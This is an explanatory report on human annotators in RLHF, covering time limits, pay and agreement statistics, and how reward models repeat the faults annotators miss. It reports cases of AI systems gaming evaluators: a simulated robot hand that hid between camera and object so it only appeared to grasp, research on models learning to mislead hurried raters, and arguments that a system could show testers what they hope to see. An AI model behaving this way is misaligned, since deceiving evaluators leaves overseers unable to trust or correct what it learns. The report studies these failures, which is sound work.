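# Time pressure, fatigue and disagreement among human annotators of AI outputs

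## What annotators do and what they would have to notice

Human annotators are people whom AI developers pay to judge what AI models produce. They pick the better of two answers, score conversations, check claims, and write down what a good answer should contain. Developers use these judgements to test models and, mainly, to train them, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training strengthens whatever the judgements favour, which can include faults the annotators overlooked. Whether they overlook a fault depends on how long they have for a task, how many tasks they have already done that day, how their employer pays and checks them, and how much they know about the subject.

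### From one comparison to a training signal

The basic unit of the work is a comparison, in which an annotator judges which of two or more outputs to the same prompt is best. For example, a model writes two answers to a user's question, and the annotator reads both and uses a guideline to decide which is better. According to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, the developer and the company that supplies the annotators agree these guidelines task by task, and outsiders almost never see them. One exception is the instructions OpenAI released in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which include pages of guidance on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are.

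The annotator then chooses the better answer and, in some interfaces, rates how much better it is. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale with no tie, so the annotator had to favor one answer at least slightly. Most developers discard the degree of preference before training and keep only which answer was chosen.

A single choice carries very little information, so the developer collects many and fits a reward model to them: a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The usual bridge between choices and numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It makes the chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the gap between the two scores:

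$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $r(x,A)$ is the score of answer A. Equal scores give a 50% chance that the annotator prefers A, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. (Elo ratings in chess turn a gap in points into a chance of winning in much the same way.) The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The original model then goes back into training. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

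*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that learning from human preferences could work on tasks as complicated as Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and averaged three to five seconds per pair. An experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of human time, because people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. The question here concerns only the minority of a model's training outputs that somebody looks at.

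*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things: what the developer wants, such as a correct program; what a person with limited time approves of; and what the reward model predicts that person would approve of. The training algorithm optimizes for the prediction. The reward model therefore repeats whatever mistakes annotators tend to miss, and adds errors of its own.

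### Who the annotators are

Some annotators are crowdworkers, who pick up small tasks from an online marketplace. Others are generalists on longer contracts. Citing an investigation by the news site 404 Media, Schwartz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* that Google has thousands of "quality raters" who help test its search and AI results, and that OpenAI uses "AI trainers" in the same way.

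Paid specialists are the newer group. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) explains the demand for them. Chatbots trained on ratings sounded clever but were too unreliable to be of much use. Software was different, because a computer can check whether a program runs. No comparable check exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write rubrics, which are detailed lists of criteria for good work. Mercor, which recruits such people, says about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the better-paid end of this workforce as a mix of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs elsewhere, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

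Katya, a former journalist given a pseudonym in the Chinese report, had two quite different jobs through Mercor within a couple of weeks. In one, she wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and the criteria that made it ideal, and other people then reviewed the result. In the other, she rated conversations between a chatbot and real users on things like tone and whether the chatbot had followed instructions. On the first project, managers spoke only of "the client", and nobody told her whose model she was training or what the work was for.

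### Perverse solutions

A perverse solution is an output that satisfies a stated criterion, such as a guideline, a rubric or a reward model's score, but defeats the criterion's purpose. Suppose a rubric for legal memos gives a point for each court case cited. A memo full of real cases that are irrelevant to the client's problem would score highly but be worthless.

Any loose criterion lets some bad outputs through. The stronger worry is that hard optimisation selects for them. The standard statement of this worry is *Edge instantiation*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. *Edge instantiation* argues that for most goals people might write down or teach, the highest-scoring outcome is an extreme one that strikes people as weird. This is because maximising one feature of a solution tends to push every feature that the criterion leaves free to an extreme value, an observation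 the entry credits to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Its main example starts from a real proposal by the researcher Bill Hibbard to give AI systems the goal of making people smile. If the score counts smiles and ignores their size, the maximum is an enormous number of microscopic smiling faces.

Patching the criterion may not help much. According to the definition in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, if $X$ is the best option by some criterion and a designer adds a penalty $P$ to rule it out, the next-best option may be $X'$, the option most similar to $X$ that does not trigger $P$. In an example from the entry on edge instantiation, a machine that must fill a cauldron floods the workshop. Its owner forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it builds other machines to carry the water. Even when the owner makes the goal all-or-nothing, with no credit beyond a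 full cauldron, the machine keeps pouring to raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

The argument applies only when something is searching for whatever meets the criterion, there are too many options for anyone to list the options similar to a bad one, and nobody has a complete definition of what is valuable. It doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, which has too few options, or to chess, because the rules define a win exactly. Writing a useful memo easily meets the last two conditions.

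Each comparison an annotator makes works as a small patch, because rejecting an output lowers the score of that output and others like it. *Nearest unblocked strategy* expresses doubt that any set of human-labelled examples of "not the kind of X we mean" could cover all the ways of going wrong. Repeated rejection also has a selection effect, which requires no intent on the model's part. The variants that survive are the ones annotators did not object to, and they will include both good outputs and outputs with faults that are harder to see.

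The smiling faces and the flooded workshop are thought experiments about machines far more capable than any that existed at the time. Milder cases appeared early in practice. When Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward model only to comparisons from the start of training, their system sometimes learned to play Pong by keeping volleys going forever, neither losing points nor scoring them. The comparisons came from a program that knew the true score, so human carelessness did not cause the failure.

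### The sceptical reply and what it needs

One view is that people who look at a model's outputs would notice perverse results and reject them long before they did any harm. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes this argument about whole systems. In its example, a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might take the order too literally and ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations give a system consequential work only after it has behaved sensibly in less critical settings, and a system without common sense would fail there.

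The legal scholar John Danaher had earlier made a similar point, the "safety test objection", which holds that rigorous tests in a constrained environment should reveal whether an AI is friendly. *Context disaster*, another Arbital entry, answers that good behaviour from a weak system gives no statistical guarantee about a stronger one with more options, and that a system clever enough to model its testers could show them what they hope to see. Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* turns the objection into one about knowledge, drawing an analogy with believers who hold that any apparent evil may serve a hidden good. If someone can always suppose that an AI's good behaviour is a pretence, nothing the AI does can count as evidence against their belief that it is unfriendly.

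Annotation is a more tractable place to examine the sceptical reply, because the disagreement does not have to be about superintelligence or deliberate deception. It can be about whether a particular person, on a particular afternoon, would catch a particular fault. For that to happen, and to make a difference to training, four things have to be true:

- The fault is visible in what the annotator sees.
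- The annotator has the time and the knowledge to see it.
- The annotator has reason to report it.
- The report survives aggregation, the pooling of many judgements into one reward model.

An annotator catches a fault only if all of these conditions hold for the same output. If each held nine times in ten, independently of the others, annotators would still miss about a third of faults.

The sceptics have a strong case about gross failures, which easily meet all four conditions. An annotator needs no training to object to a flooded room. Subtle failures are harder to notice because the annotator has to know a criterion's purpose to see that an output defeats it, and Katya knew only that there was a client. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics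 among their working conditions.

Aggregation is the easiest of the four to forget. Suppose that 100 annotators compare a flawed but impressive answer with a sound but duller one. Ten spot the flaw and choose the sound answer, and the other ninety choose the flawed one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the flawed answer scores higher by $\ln(90/10)$, or about 2.2, and training shifts the model toward it. Now suppose that the two answers look equally good to anyone who misses the flaw. The ninety split evenly, and the sound answer wins 55 to 45. So a minority of careful annotators can correct a fault that brings no apparent advantage. Perverse solutions are harder to correct this way because they usually do bring one, having scored well on what the guideline asks for.

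Narayanan and Kapoor rely partly on people who inspect outputs, but they expect the main defences to lie downstream, in security measures and in the institutions that control important decisions. Poor annotation would therefore remove one of the earlier checks, but much of their position would still hold.

### The robot hand

The best-known early case appears in *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the OpenAI blog post that announced the research in the 2017 paper. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

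Presumably, the hand moved at random early in training and in some clips happened to overlap the object on the screen. Evaluators preferred those clips because they looked closer to a grasp, and the reward model came to score overlap highly. Lining up a hand with a camera is much easier than closing it around an object, so training probably settled on the easier movement. Each judgement could still have been accurate about what the clip showed.

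The evaluators couldn't see the fault because a flat image gave them too little sense of depth. More time or a degree in robotics would have done little to help someone looking at the same clip. Reporting a suspicion would also have been difficult, at least under the written instructions that Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors for other simulated robots and for Atari games. Contractors on the robot tasks were told, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", and those on the Atari games were told to avoid answering "can't tell" unless they were truly confused. These rules are sensible for quick work, but they also steer a person with a vague doubt toward a definite answer.

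If an evaluator had pressed "can't tell" anyway, the doubt would not have affected the reward model, because the system left such comparisons out of its data. A vote against the trick would have counted, but the method assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random, which limits how far a single surprising vote can move the scores. That assumption is reasonable because people do press the wrong key, but it also makes a lone correct objection hard to distinguish from a mistake.

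OpenAI's researchers did notice the problem, and they solved it by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. It is fair to call this a success, since the failure came up in a harmless setting and the developers redesigned the task. But the fix came after people who knew the system well had worked out what was wrong, and nothing suggests that routine comparisons would have exposed the problem.

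The 2017 example involved a crude robot and a simple trick. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes the same gap in more recent systems. It reports an impression, based on working experience and not measurement, that AI systems are improving faster at making their work seem good than at doing good work, especially where the work is hard to check.

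### The false approval rate

Measuring it requires a number that isolates the wrong outputs. The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that annotators accept as right:

$$\text{false approval rate} = \frac{\text{wrong outputs that annotators accept}}{\text{all wrong outputs}}$$

The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that annotators accept. Wen and colleagues, who call it the false positive rate, used it in experiments on wrong answers that look convincing. The rate can be high even when annotators are right nearly all the time. Suppose 10 of 100 outputs are wrong, and annotators accept all 90 good ones and 6 of the bad ones. They have judged 94% of the outputs correctly, but their false approval rate is 60%.

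Calculating the rate requires an independent way of knowing which outputs are wrong. Wen and colleagues use the conclusions experts would reach without a time limit, but this standard is too expensive to apply to training data at scale. Developers can instead estimate the rate on a sample with known answers, though the estimate holds only for the kinds of fault in that sample. An evaluator who catches every dropped object may still approve every hand that hovers in front of the camera, in which case training will favour hovering.

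## How long annotators spend on each judgement

Figures for annotators' time are either logged times, which record how long someone took over a judgement, or timers and targets, which show how long an employer allows or expects for a task. An annotator may finish well within a timer or target, or run over it. Research papers mostly publish logged times. Public information about commercial annotation is mostly about timers and targets, and most of it comes from workers.

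### Logged times in research

Comparing text takes far longer than the three to five seconds that contractors spent on each pair of video clips in 2017. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies from a public Anthropic dataset while software logged their on-screen activity. Each annotator made 100 judgements about helpfulness, 100 about harmlessness, or both. Excluding idle pauses, the average judgement took 56 to 57 seconds, and the median was about 48 seconds.

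Adults read English at roughly 240 words a minute, so 57 seconds is enough to read about 230 words. If the conversation so far and both replies were longer than that, the average annotator was probably skimming or had decided before reaching the end. Annotators may have worked at this pace without pressure from an employer, since He and colleagues set out to capture how people judge naturally.

*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports times in the same range for 15 professional annotators, split into three groups of five. Choosing between two outputs took 45.2 seconds on average, rating on a five-point scale took 52.8, and the paper's own scheme, which also lets annotators record hesitation, took 38.1. With only five people in each group, the differences between these averages could easily be due to who was in which group. The finding that all three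 averages are under a minute is probably more reliable.

Annotators take much longer to judge long, difficult material. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) reports a time of 419 seconds, about seven minutes, just to choose between two long responses. The questions were deliberately difficult, and the model had answered them from a source document such as a news article, a Wikipedia page or a research paper. When annotators also highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons for each, the time rose only to 455 seconds, even though they marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per response. CH-Wang and colleagues think the extra work added little time because annotators already had to read closely and form a view before choosing.

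Even in seven minutes, an annotator can read only about 1,700 words. Research papers are often several times that long, so an annotator working at the average pace could not have checked a response against a whole paper. Most of the 4.7 complaints were presumably about things visible in the response itself.

Annotators for OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021), an early model that searched the web and cited what it found, took longer still, at about 10 minutes per comparison. Writing an example answer took them about 15 minutes. OpenAI paid these contractors by the hour, not by the task, and most of them had a degree. In the full procedure, they read each answer with its references, rated how trustworthy the references were, marked how well each claim was supported, and then chose between the answers. For most of the project, OpenAI required the full procedure in only one comparison out of ten, so the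 10-minute average mixes thorough judgements with abbreviated ones.

Even at this pace, annotators were asked to judge whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, not whether the claim was true, because OpenAI's researchers thought independent fact-checking would be too difficult and subjective. A claim copied faithfully from a respectable but mistaken source would therefore pass. When the researchers later compared the model's answers with answers people had written on Reddit, they used shorter instructions that did tell annotators to look up any claim that was not obvious.

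Time per comparison can mislead when one task yields several comparisons. Annotators for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine outputs at once, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Someone who spent 18 minutes on such a ranking would appear to have made a comparison every 30 seconds, even if they had read each output carefully. CH-Wang and colleagues describe their method as more than nine times faster per training pair, but annotators don't read any faster; a model rewrites each passage they dislike, and every rewrite supplies another pair.

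### Google's timers

Much of the public information about commercial time limits concerns Google's contractors. In 2023 six of them talked to Bloomberg about their work on Bard, the chatbot later renamed Gemini. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) describes a growing workload, more complicated tasks, and documents with deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. In a statement from the Alphabet Workers Union, a rater who had worked for Google for ten years said raters usually got two or three minutes for tasks that needed ten minutes to verify. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, which summarises an Insider investigation, gives time limits ranging from 60 seconds to several minutes.

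The instructions suited that pace. According to Alba, annotators were to spot misleading content from what they already knew or from a "quick web search", and a helpfulness rating did not require "a rigorous fact check". The guidelines classed it as a minor error when a sample AI answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. That seems defensible for a film date, but the same instructions included an example about finding the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, where a wrong number would be serious.

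Google replied that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone, presentation or other qualities. It added that the ratings did not directly affect its models' output, that it had other ways of improving accuracy, and that its suppliers, as the employers, decided hours and tasks. Three minutes may be enough to judge tone, but this cannot explain every task, since the guidelines also required annotators to make sure that responses contained no inaccurate or deceptive information. The ratings could also have had an indirect effect. If Google used them to choose between two versions of a model, a fault that annotators missed could still reach the public.

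Accounts from 2025 describe longer texts and, in some cases, time limits that had been cut. Many come from workers at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary. The Nation (2025) reported that GlobalLogic employed about 1,400 annotators under a contract with Google, and the company declined to comment to the magazine. In September 2025 the Guardian reported that the timer for one set of tasks had dropped from 30 minutes to 15, for responses of about 500 words each. Wired reported five-minute timers the same month. A contractor on Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that year about days spent only on fact-checking, at five minutes a task, with managers watching the time closely.

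These accounts may overlap, because few annotators are free to speak. An organiser from the Alphabet Workers Union appears in the Nation article, and the union belongs to the organisation that helped to run the survey. But the three-minute deadlines appear in documents as well as in interviews, and Google did not dispute them in its published replies in 2023, though it did dispute workers' claims that software flagged them for exceeding time targets.

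Reporting in 2026 has focused more on hours and job security. In June, *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours* (Bitter, 2026) described high pay, chaotic scheduling and unexplained dismissals. Higher pay may lead to more careful work, but it is weak evidence of how much time annotators have for each judgement.

### The survey of US data workers

The broadest figures on time targets come from a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, which AWU-CWA and TechEquity ran between April and July 2025. Fifteen of the workers also gave interviews of about an hour. Of the respondents, 69% had time targets, and more than half of those felt the targets were often too short to complete the task accurately. Over 60% skipped tasks or passed them to someone else for lack of time at least occasionally, and 33% did so every week.

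If everyone answered the question, 69% is about 110 people, so "more than half" of them could be as few as 56, a little over a third of the sample. The report gives no base for the figures on skipping, so 60% would be about 96 people if it refers to all respondents, or 66 if it refers only to those with time targets.

A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, and both want better conditions for these workers. They tested the questions on union members, then distributed the survey through social media and worker networks. People with a grievance are more likely to see and answer such a survey, so the true share who find their targets too short could be well below half. The 69% figure should be less biased, because whether a job has a time target is a matter of fact. But the sample leans toward certain employers, including GlobalLogic and Telus, which both supply annotators for Google products.

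The respondents also did many different jobs. One interviewee had five minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours, but that is content moderation, not judging an AI's answers. A former worker for the annotation platform Outlier described a task closer to judging AI answers, which was to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback in five minutes. A survey of this kind can show that such cases exist and are not rare among its respondents, but it cannot show how common they are across the industry. The survey also did not measure what hurried workers missed.

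An annotator who skips a long or difficult output is being more honest than one who guesses, and if a colleague with more time takes it over, the developer gets a better judgement. But if all the annotators have the same target, they may keep skipping the output until someone guesses, or nobody may judge it at all. The outputs that most need checking would then get the worst judgements or none, and the completed tasks would make the annotators look more reliable than they are.

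### What a limit leaves for checking

A short calculation gives a sense of what these limits allow. An annotator with $T$ minutes to compare responses totalling $W$ words, who reads at $v$ words a minute and wants to check $n$ factual claims, has this much time for each claim:

$$t = \frac{T - W/v}{n}$$

An annotator who reads 240 words a minute needs a little over four minutes to read two 500-word responses. If the responses contain 20 factual claims between them, and properly checking each claim (finding a source, reading the relevant part and comparing) takes two minutes, checking them all would take another 40 minutes.

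| Time limit | Left after reading | Time per claim | Claims properly checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 25 min 50 s | 78 s | 12 of 20 |
| 15 minutes | 10 min 50 s | 33 s | 5 of 20 |
| 5 minutes | 50 s | 2.5 s | none |
| 3 minutes | reading unfinished | none | none |

Halving the limit from 30 minutes to 15 removes nearly 60% of the checking time, because reading takes just as long. If one of the 20 claims is false and the annotator picks claims to check at random, the chance of catching it falls from 60% to 25%. With a five-minute limit, the annotator has less than a minute for everything other than reading, and can catch the false claim only if they already know it is false or find it suspicious.

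The calculation leaves out the time needed to read the prompt, consult the guidelines and, in some tasks, write an explanation, all of which reduce the time for checking. In other ways, it underestimates how much an annotator can check. The figure of 500 words comes from the Guardian's account of the 15-minute tasks, and the five-minute tasks may have used shorter texts. If a task shows only one response, reading takes about two minutes, which leaves nearly three on a five-minute timer. Experienced annotators also start with the dates, doses and quotations that most often turn out wrong, rather than picking claims at random.

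A longer limit gives annotators time to check but doesn't ensure that they do. The annotators in the *PERSONAJUDGE* study typically finished in under a minute, and people allowed 15 minutes may do the same if they think they have seen enough. Annotators who overrun may also lose their pay for the task, so many will aim to finish with time to spare.

### Which faults need the time

People generally make fewer mistakes when they take longer over a decision, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. Beyond some point more time adds little, and for simple judgements that point can come early. In 2016 Maddalena and colleagues tested time limits on relevance judgements, in which crowdworkers decide whether a document is relevant to a search topic, and found that short limits did little harm. A title and a few telling words are often enough to decide, so the text a hurried reader skips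 mostly would not have changed the answer.

This is good evidence about faults that are obvious in an AI's output, such as an answer to a different question, a rude tone, or a refusal to help with something harmless. Alba reports that one of Google's contractors asked for words that could be made from seven letters and received a list of 43 suggestions, the last 42 of which were the word "WOKE". Annotators don't need 15 minutes to spot faults like these, so a three-minute deadline is a sensible way to save time.

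It is poor evidence about faults that annotators can find only by looking something up. Each claim needs its own search, and time spent on one search doesn't shorten the next, so some claims go unchecked when time runs out. A fluent, fully relevant paragraph can contain an invented quotation or a wrong dose. The experiments by Wen and colleagues, with limits of three and ten minutes, give more direct evidence about such faults because their annotators had to decide whether answers were correct.

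Perverse solutions often involve both a quick check and a slow one, as with the legal memo padded with real but irrelevant cases. An annotator can confirm in seconds that a case exists, but has to read part of the judgment to find that it has no bearing on the client's problem. Under a short time limit, the annotator will tend to make only the quick check, which the memo passes and the rubric rewards.

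Taking a long time over a judgement does not prove that an annotator was careful. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) had six trained annotators at Google judge summaries of 500 articles in a familiar interface and 500 in a new one that let them highlight words. Google paid them by the day regardless of output, so they had little reason to rush. They took longer in the new interface, relative to the length of the text, but agreed less, with an average kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.46 against 0.59. The new task was harder because they had to rank as many of the five summaries as they thought worthwhile instead of picking the best, and they had already used the old interface for six months. Agreement in the new interface had risen to 0.52 by the last 100 annotations. Gooding and colleagues attribute the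 lower agreement to unfamiliarity and difficulty, which would also explain much of the extra time. The study measured agreement about quality, not detection of known faults, so it cannot show whether slower annotators miss less.

Developers also have to choose between more careful judgements and more of them. At 10 minutes each, the 21,548 comparisons for *WebGPT* would take about 3,600 hours. At 57 seconds each, the same hours would have produced well over 200,000. Stiennon and colleagues faced a similar choice in their 2020 work on training models to summarise. According to Gooding and colleagues, pooling three people's judgements of the same pair would have improved agreement, but the researchers preferred to collect about one judgement per pair and cover more pairs.

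Preferring many quick judgements to fewer slow ones can be reasonable. Suppose that an annotator who takes five minutes chooses the better output 85% of the time, and one who takes a minute does so 70% of the time. Five one-minute annotators cost the same as the slower one, and if their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be right about 84% of the time. The developer loses almost no accuracy and gains the option of spreading the five judgements over different outputs. But the mistakes are independent only when they come from causes such as distraction or a slip of the mouse. If one output has a fault that takes four minutes to find, none of the five has time to find it, and most of them will choose whichever output looks better.

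## How often annotators agree and what happens when they do not

Agreement between annotators has become the standard measure of annotation quality because developers can compare several judgements of the same output but usually cannot check whether they are right. Measuring agreement works well for spotting careless annotators, but it is a poor way to find faults that most annotators miss.

### How to measure agreement

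Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. Some of it is luck: two people who tossed coins to choose between two outputs would agree half the time. The usual correction is a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both annotators answered at random but gave each answer as often as they do now. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for anything lower. With two answers, each used half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5, so raw agreement of 73% gives a kappa of 0.23/0.5, or 0.46, which is a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

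For more than two annotators, Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend Fleiss' kappa when everyone judges the same items and Krippendorff's alpha when different people judge different items, as usually happens with a large pool. Both are interpreted in much the same way as Cohen's kappa. For ratings on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts large gaps between ratings more heavily than small ones. With the common quadratic weights, a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

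Correcting for chance matters most when annotators are looking for something rare. Suppose two annotators each check the same 1,000 outputs, flag 20 as faulty, and give the same verdict on 970. Their raw agreement is 97%. But each must have flagged 15 outputs that the other did not, so both flagged only five of the 35 outputs that either did. Chance alone would produce agreement of $0.98^2 + 0.02^2$, or 96.08%, so kappa is only about 0.23.

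In real studies, kappa has been close to 0 even when annotators almost always agreed. *PairPref* (2026) is a benchmark for when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user's preferences. In one check of its 400 test situations, two annotators agreed 97.75% of the time. The agreement expected by chance was 97.77%, so kappa was −0.010, and the figures imply that the annotators never both objected to the same situation. In *ragR* (2026), which evaluates answers that a model builds from retrieved documents, two annotators differed on only one of 30 statements, yet kappa was exactly 0 because one of them had accepted every statement. Kappa cannot rise above 0 when one annotator never objects, however carefully the other works.

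The *ragR* evaluation also reports Gwet's AC1, which stays high in such cases. A high value is reasonable if the question is whether two annotators mostly give the same answers. The overlap between the outputs they flag is a better measure than either statistic of whether they would find the same faults.

### Published rates

Annotators who choose between two outputs usually agree 60% to 77% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study by Stiennon and colleagues, contractors comparing two summaries agreed 72% of the time, excluding comparisons where one of them had no preference. OpenAI had given them paid training and feedback, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and dismissed the lowest performers. The researchers, who knew the task well, agreed with each other 73% of the time on one subset of the data.

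*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that contractors who had passed a screening test agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a separate group who had not taken it. There is no sign that screening raised agreement, though it may have improved the judgements in other ways.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant and selected them by the quality of their writing rather than how often they agreed with others. On average, they agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, equivalent to a kappa of 0.26 if chance agreement is 50%.

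Annotators tend to agree more about harm than about helpfulness. Student annotators for *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, agreed 86% of the time on which output was less harmful and 70% of the time on which was more helpful. *Athena* (2024), a study of AI agents, found a kappa of 0.76 for safety and 0.44 for helpfulness, and attributed the gap to annotators' different ideas of helpfulness.

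Some high figures come from data that researchers have filtered for agreement. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA collected ratings from about 1,000 annotators in the United States. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, began at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after the team clarified the guidelines, removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others, and kept only the three closest ratings for each output. Dropping the outputs that were still in dispute raised it to 0.791. By then the team and its supplier had excluded about half of the annotations, so the final figure is high partly because of the filtering.

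Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual annotations, including samples left out of the published dataset. They calculated which output each annotator preferred and found a weighted kappa of 0.389, compared with 0.268 for MultiPref, another dataset. Meta's annotators for *Llama 2* (2023) rated helpfulness on a seven-point scale. Their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC2 (a version of AC1 for ordered scales), ranged from 0.37 to 0.55.

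Later studies have found similar levels of agreement. In Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, 33 graduate students relabelled 720 items from Anthropic's data. They had three options, including "no preference", and chose the same one 59% of the time. Crowdworkers for *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scored how well AI assistants support people's control over their own lives, and alpha between one person's scores and the average of the others' was 0.320. *SHARD* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.48 for helpfulness, based on only 50 pairs. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four labels. They were unanimous on 39% of items and split two to one on 53%, so any two of them agreed about 57% of the time.

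| Source | Task | Who judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Better of two summaries | Trained contractors | 72% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Ranking a model's outputs | Screened contractors; unscreened contractors | 73%; 77% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Better of two chatbot replies | Crowdworkers against researchers | 63% |
| *Llama 2*, 2023 | Helpfulness, seven-point scale | Three annotators per item | AC2 0.37–0.55 |
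| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | Helpfulness, five-point scale | About 1,000 US annotators | Weighted κ 0.47 before filtering, 0.79 after |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | Better of two outputs, or a tie (MultiPref) | Four annotators per pair | Weighted κ 0.27 |
| *RMB*, 2024 | Better of two outputs | Students | 70% helpfulness, 86% harmlessness |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025 | Better of two replies, or neither | Graduate students | 59%, κ 0.40 |
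| *HumanAgencyBench*, 2025 | Scoring assistants' responses | 468 crowdworkers | α 0.32 |
| *SHARD*, 2026 | More helpful of two outputs, or a tie | Three crowdworkers per pair | κ 0.48 |
| *SocialArena*, 2026 | One of four labels | Three annotators per item | 57% between any two |

The table shows that moderate agreement is normal, even among people who know the task well. The tasks, scales and statistics differ too much for it to show a trend.

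### Close pairs and repeated judgements

Annotators agree more often when the two outputs differ more. In the 2020 summarisation study, the researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons, between a model's summary and one written by a person, and about 65% of the time on the hardest, between two summaries from the same trained model.

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) includes two examples from summarisation data that show how widely agreement can vary. In each, 22 annotators chose between two summaries. They split 11 to 11 over two similar versions of a question about a road trip, but all 22 chose a clear summary of a post about a relationship over a muddled one.

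Reward models also predict annotators' choices less accurately when annotators see little difference between the outputs. For *Llama 2*, Meta asked annotators how much better their chosen output was. Its safety reward model matched their choice 94% of the time when they had called the output "significantly better", and 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, when they had called it "negligibly better" or were unsure.

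Training produces many of these close pairs because developers keep collecting comparisons of outputs from the newest version of a model, and two outputs from the same model tend to be alike. Meta tried to make the outputs more different by sampling them from two variants of its model and varying the randomness of the sampling.

Agreement can also rise as the AI being judged is trained. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) had 50 people judge each pair of clips of a simulated figure learning to stand, walk or run. Kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Early clips mostly showed aimless movement, while later pairs more often included one clearly better attempt.

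Agreement depends on the difference annotators can see between outputs. A perverse solution hides much of the real difference, so the developer cannot use agreement to measure how large it is.

Some disagreement would remain even if one person made all the judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same output 68% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called an output "much better" (73.9%) than "slightly better" (58.6%), though 75 comparisons are too few to be confident in this difference.

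Dsouza and Kovatchev had students choose between pairs of replies and, at another time, rate the same replies one by one. A student's ratings implied the same preference as their direct choice 60% of the time, and two different students' direct choices agreed 59% of the time. After correction for chance, students agreed with themselves slightly more than with each other (0.50 against 0.40).

This limits how much agreement a developer can expect. If two people had exactly the same tastes but each would repeat their own choices only 68% of the time, they would agree with each other only about 68% of the time. Much of what looks like disagreement between people may be inconsistency in each person's own choices.

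### Why agreement is not accuracy

If two annotators are each right with probability $a$ on a two-way choice, and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$p_o = a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

Agreement of 73% then implies that each annotator is right about 84% of the time. The equation has a second solution, 16%, because annotators who are each wrong about 84% of the time would agree just as often.

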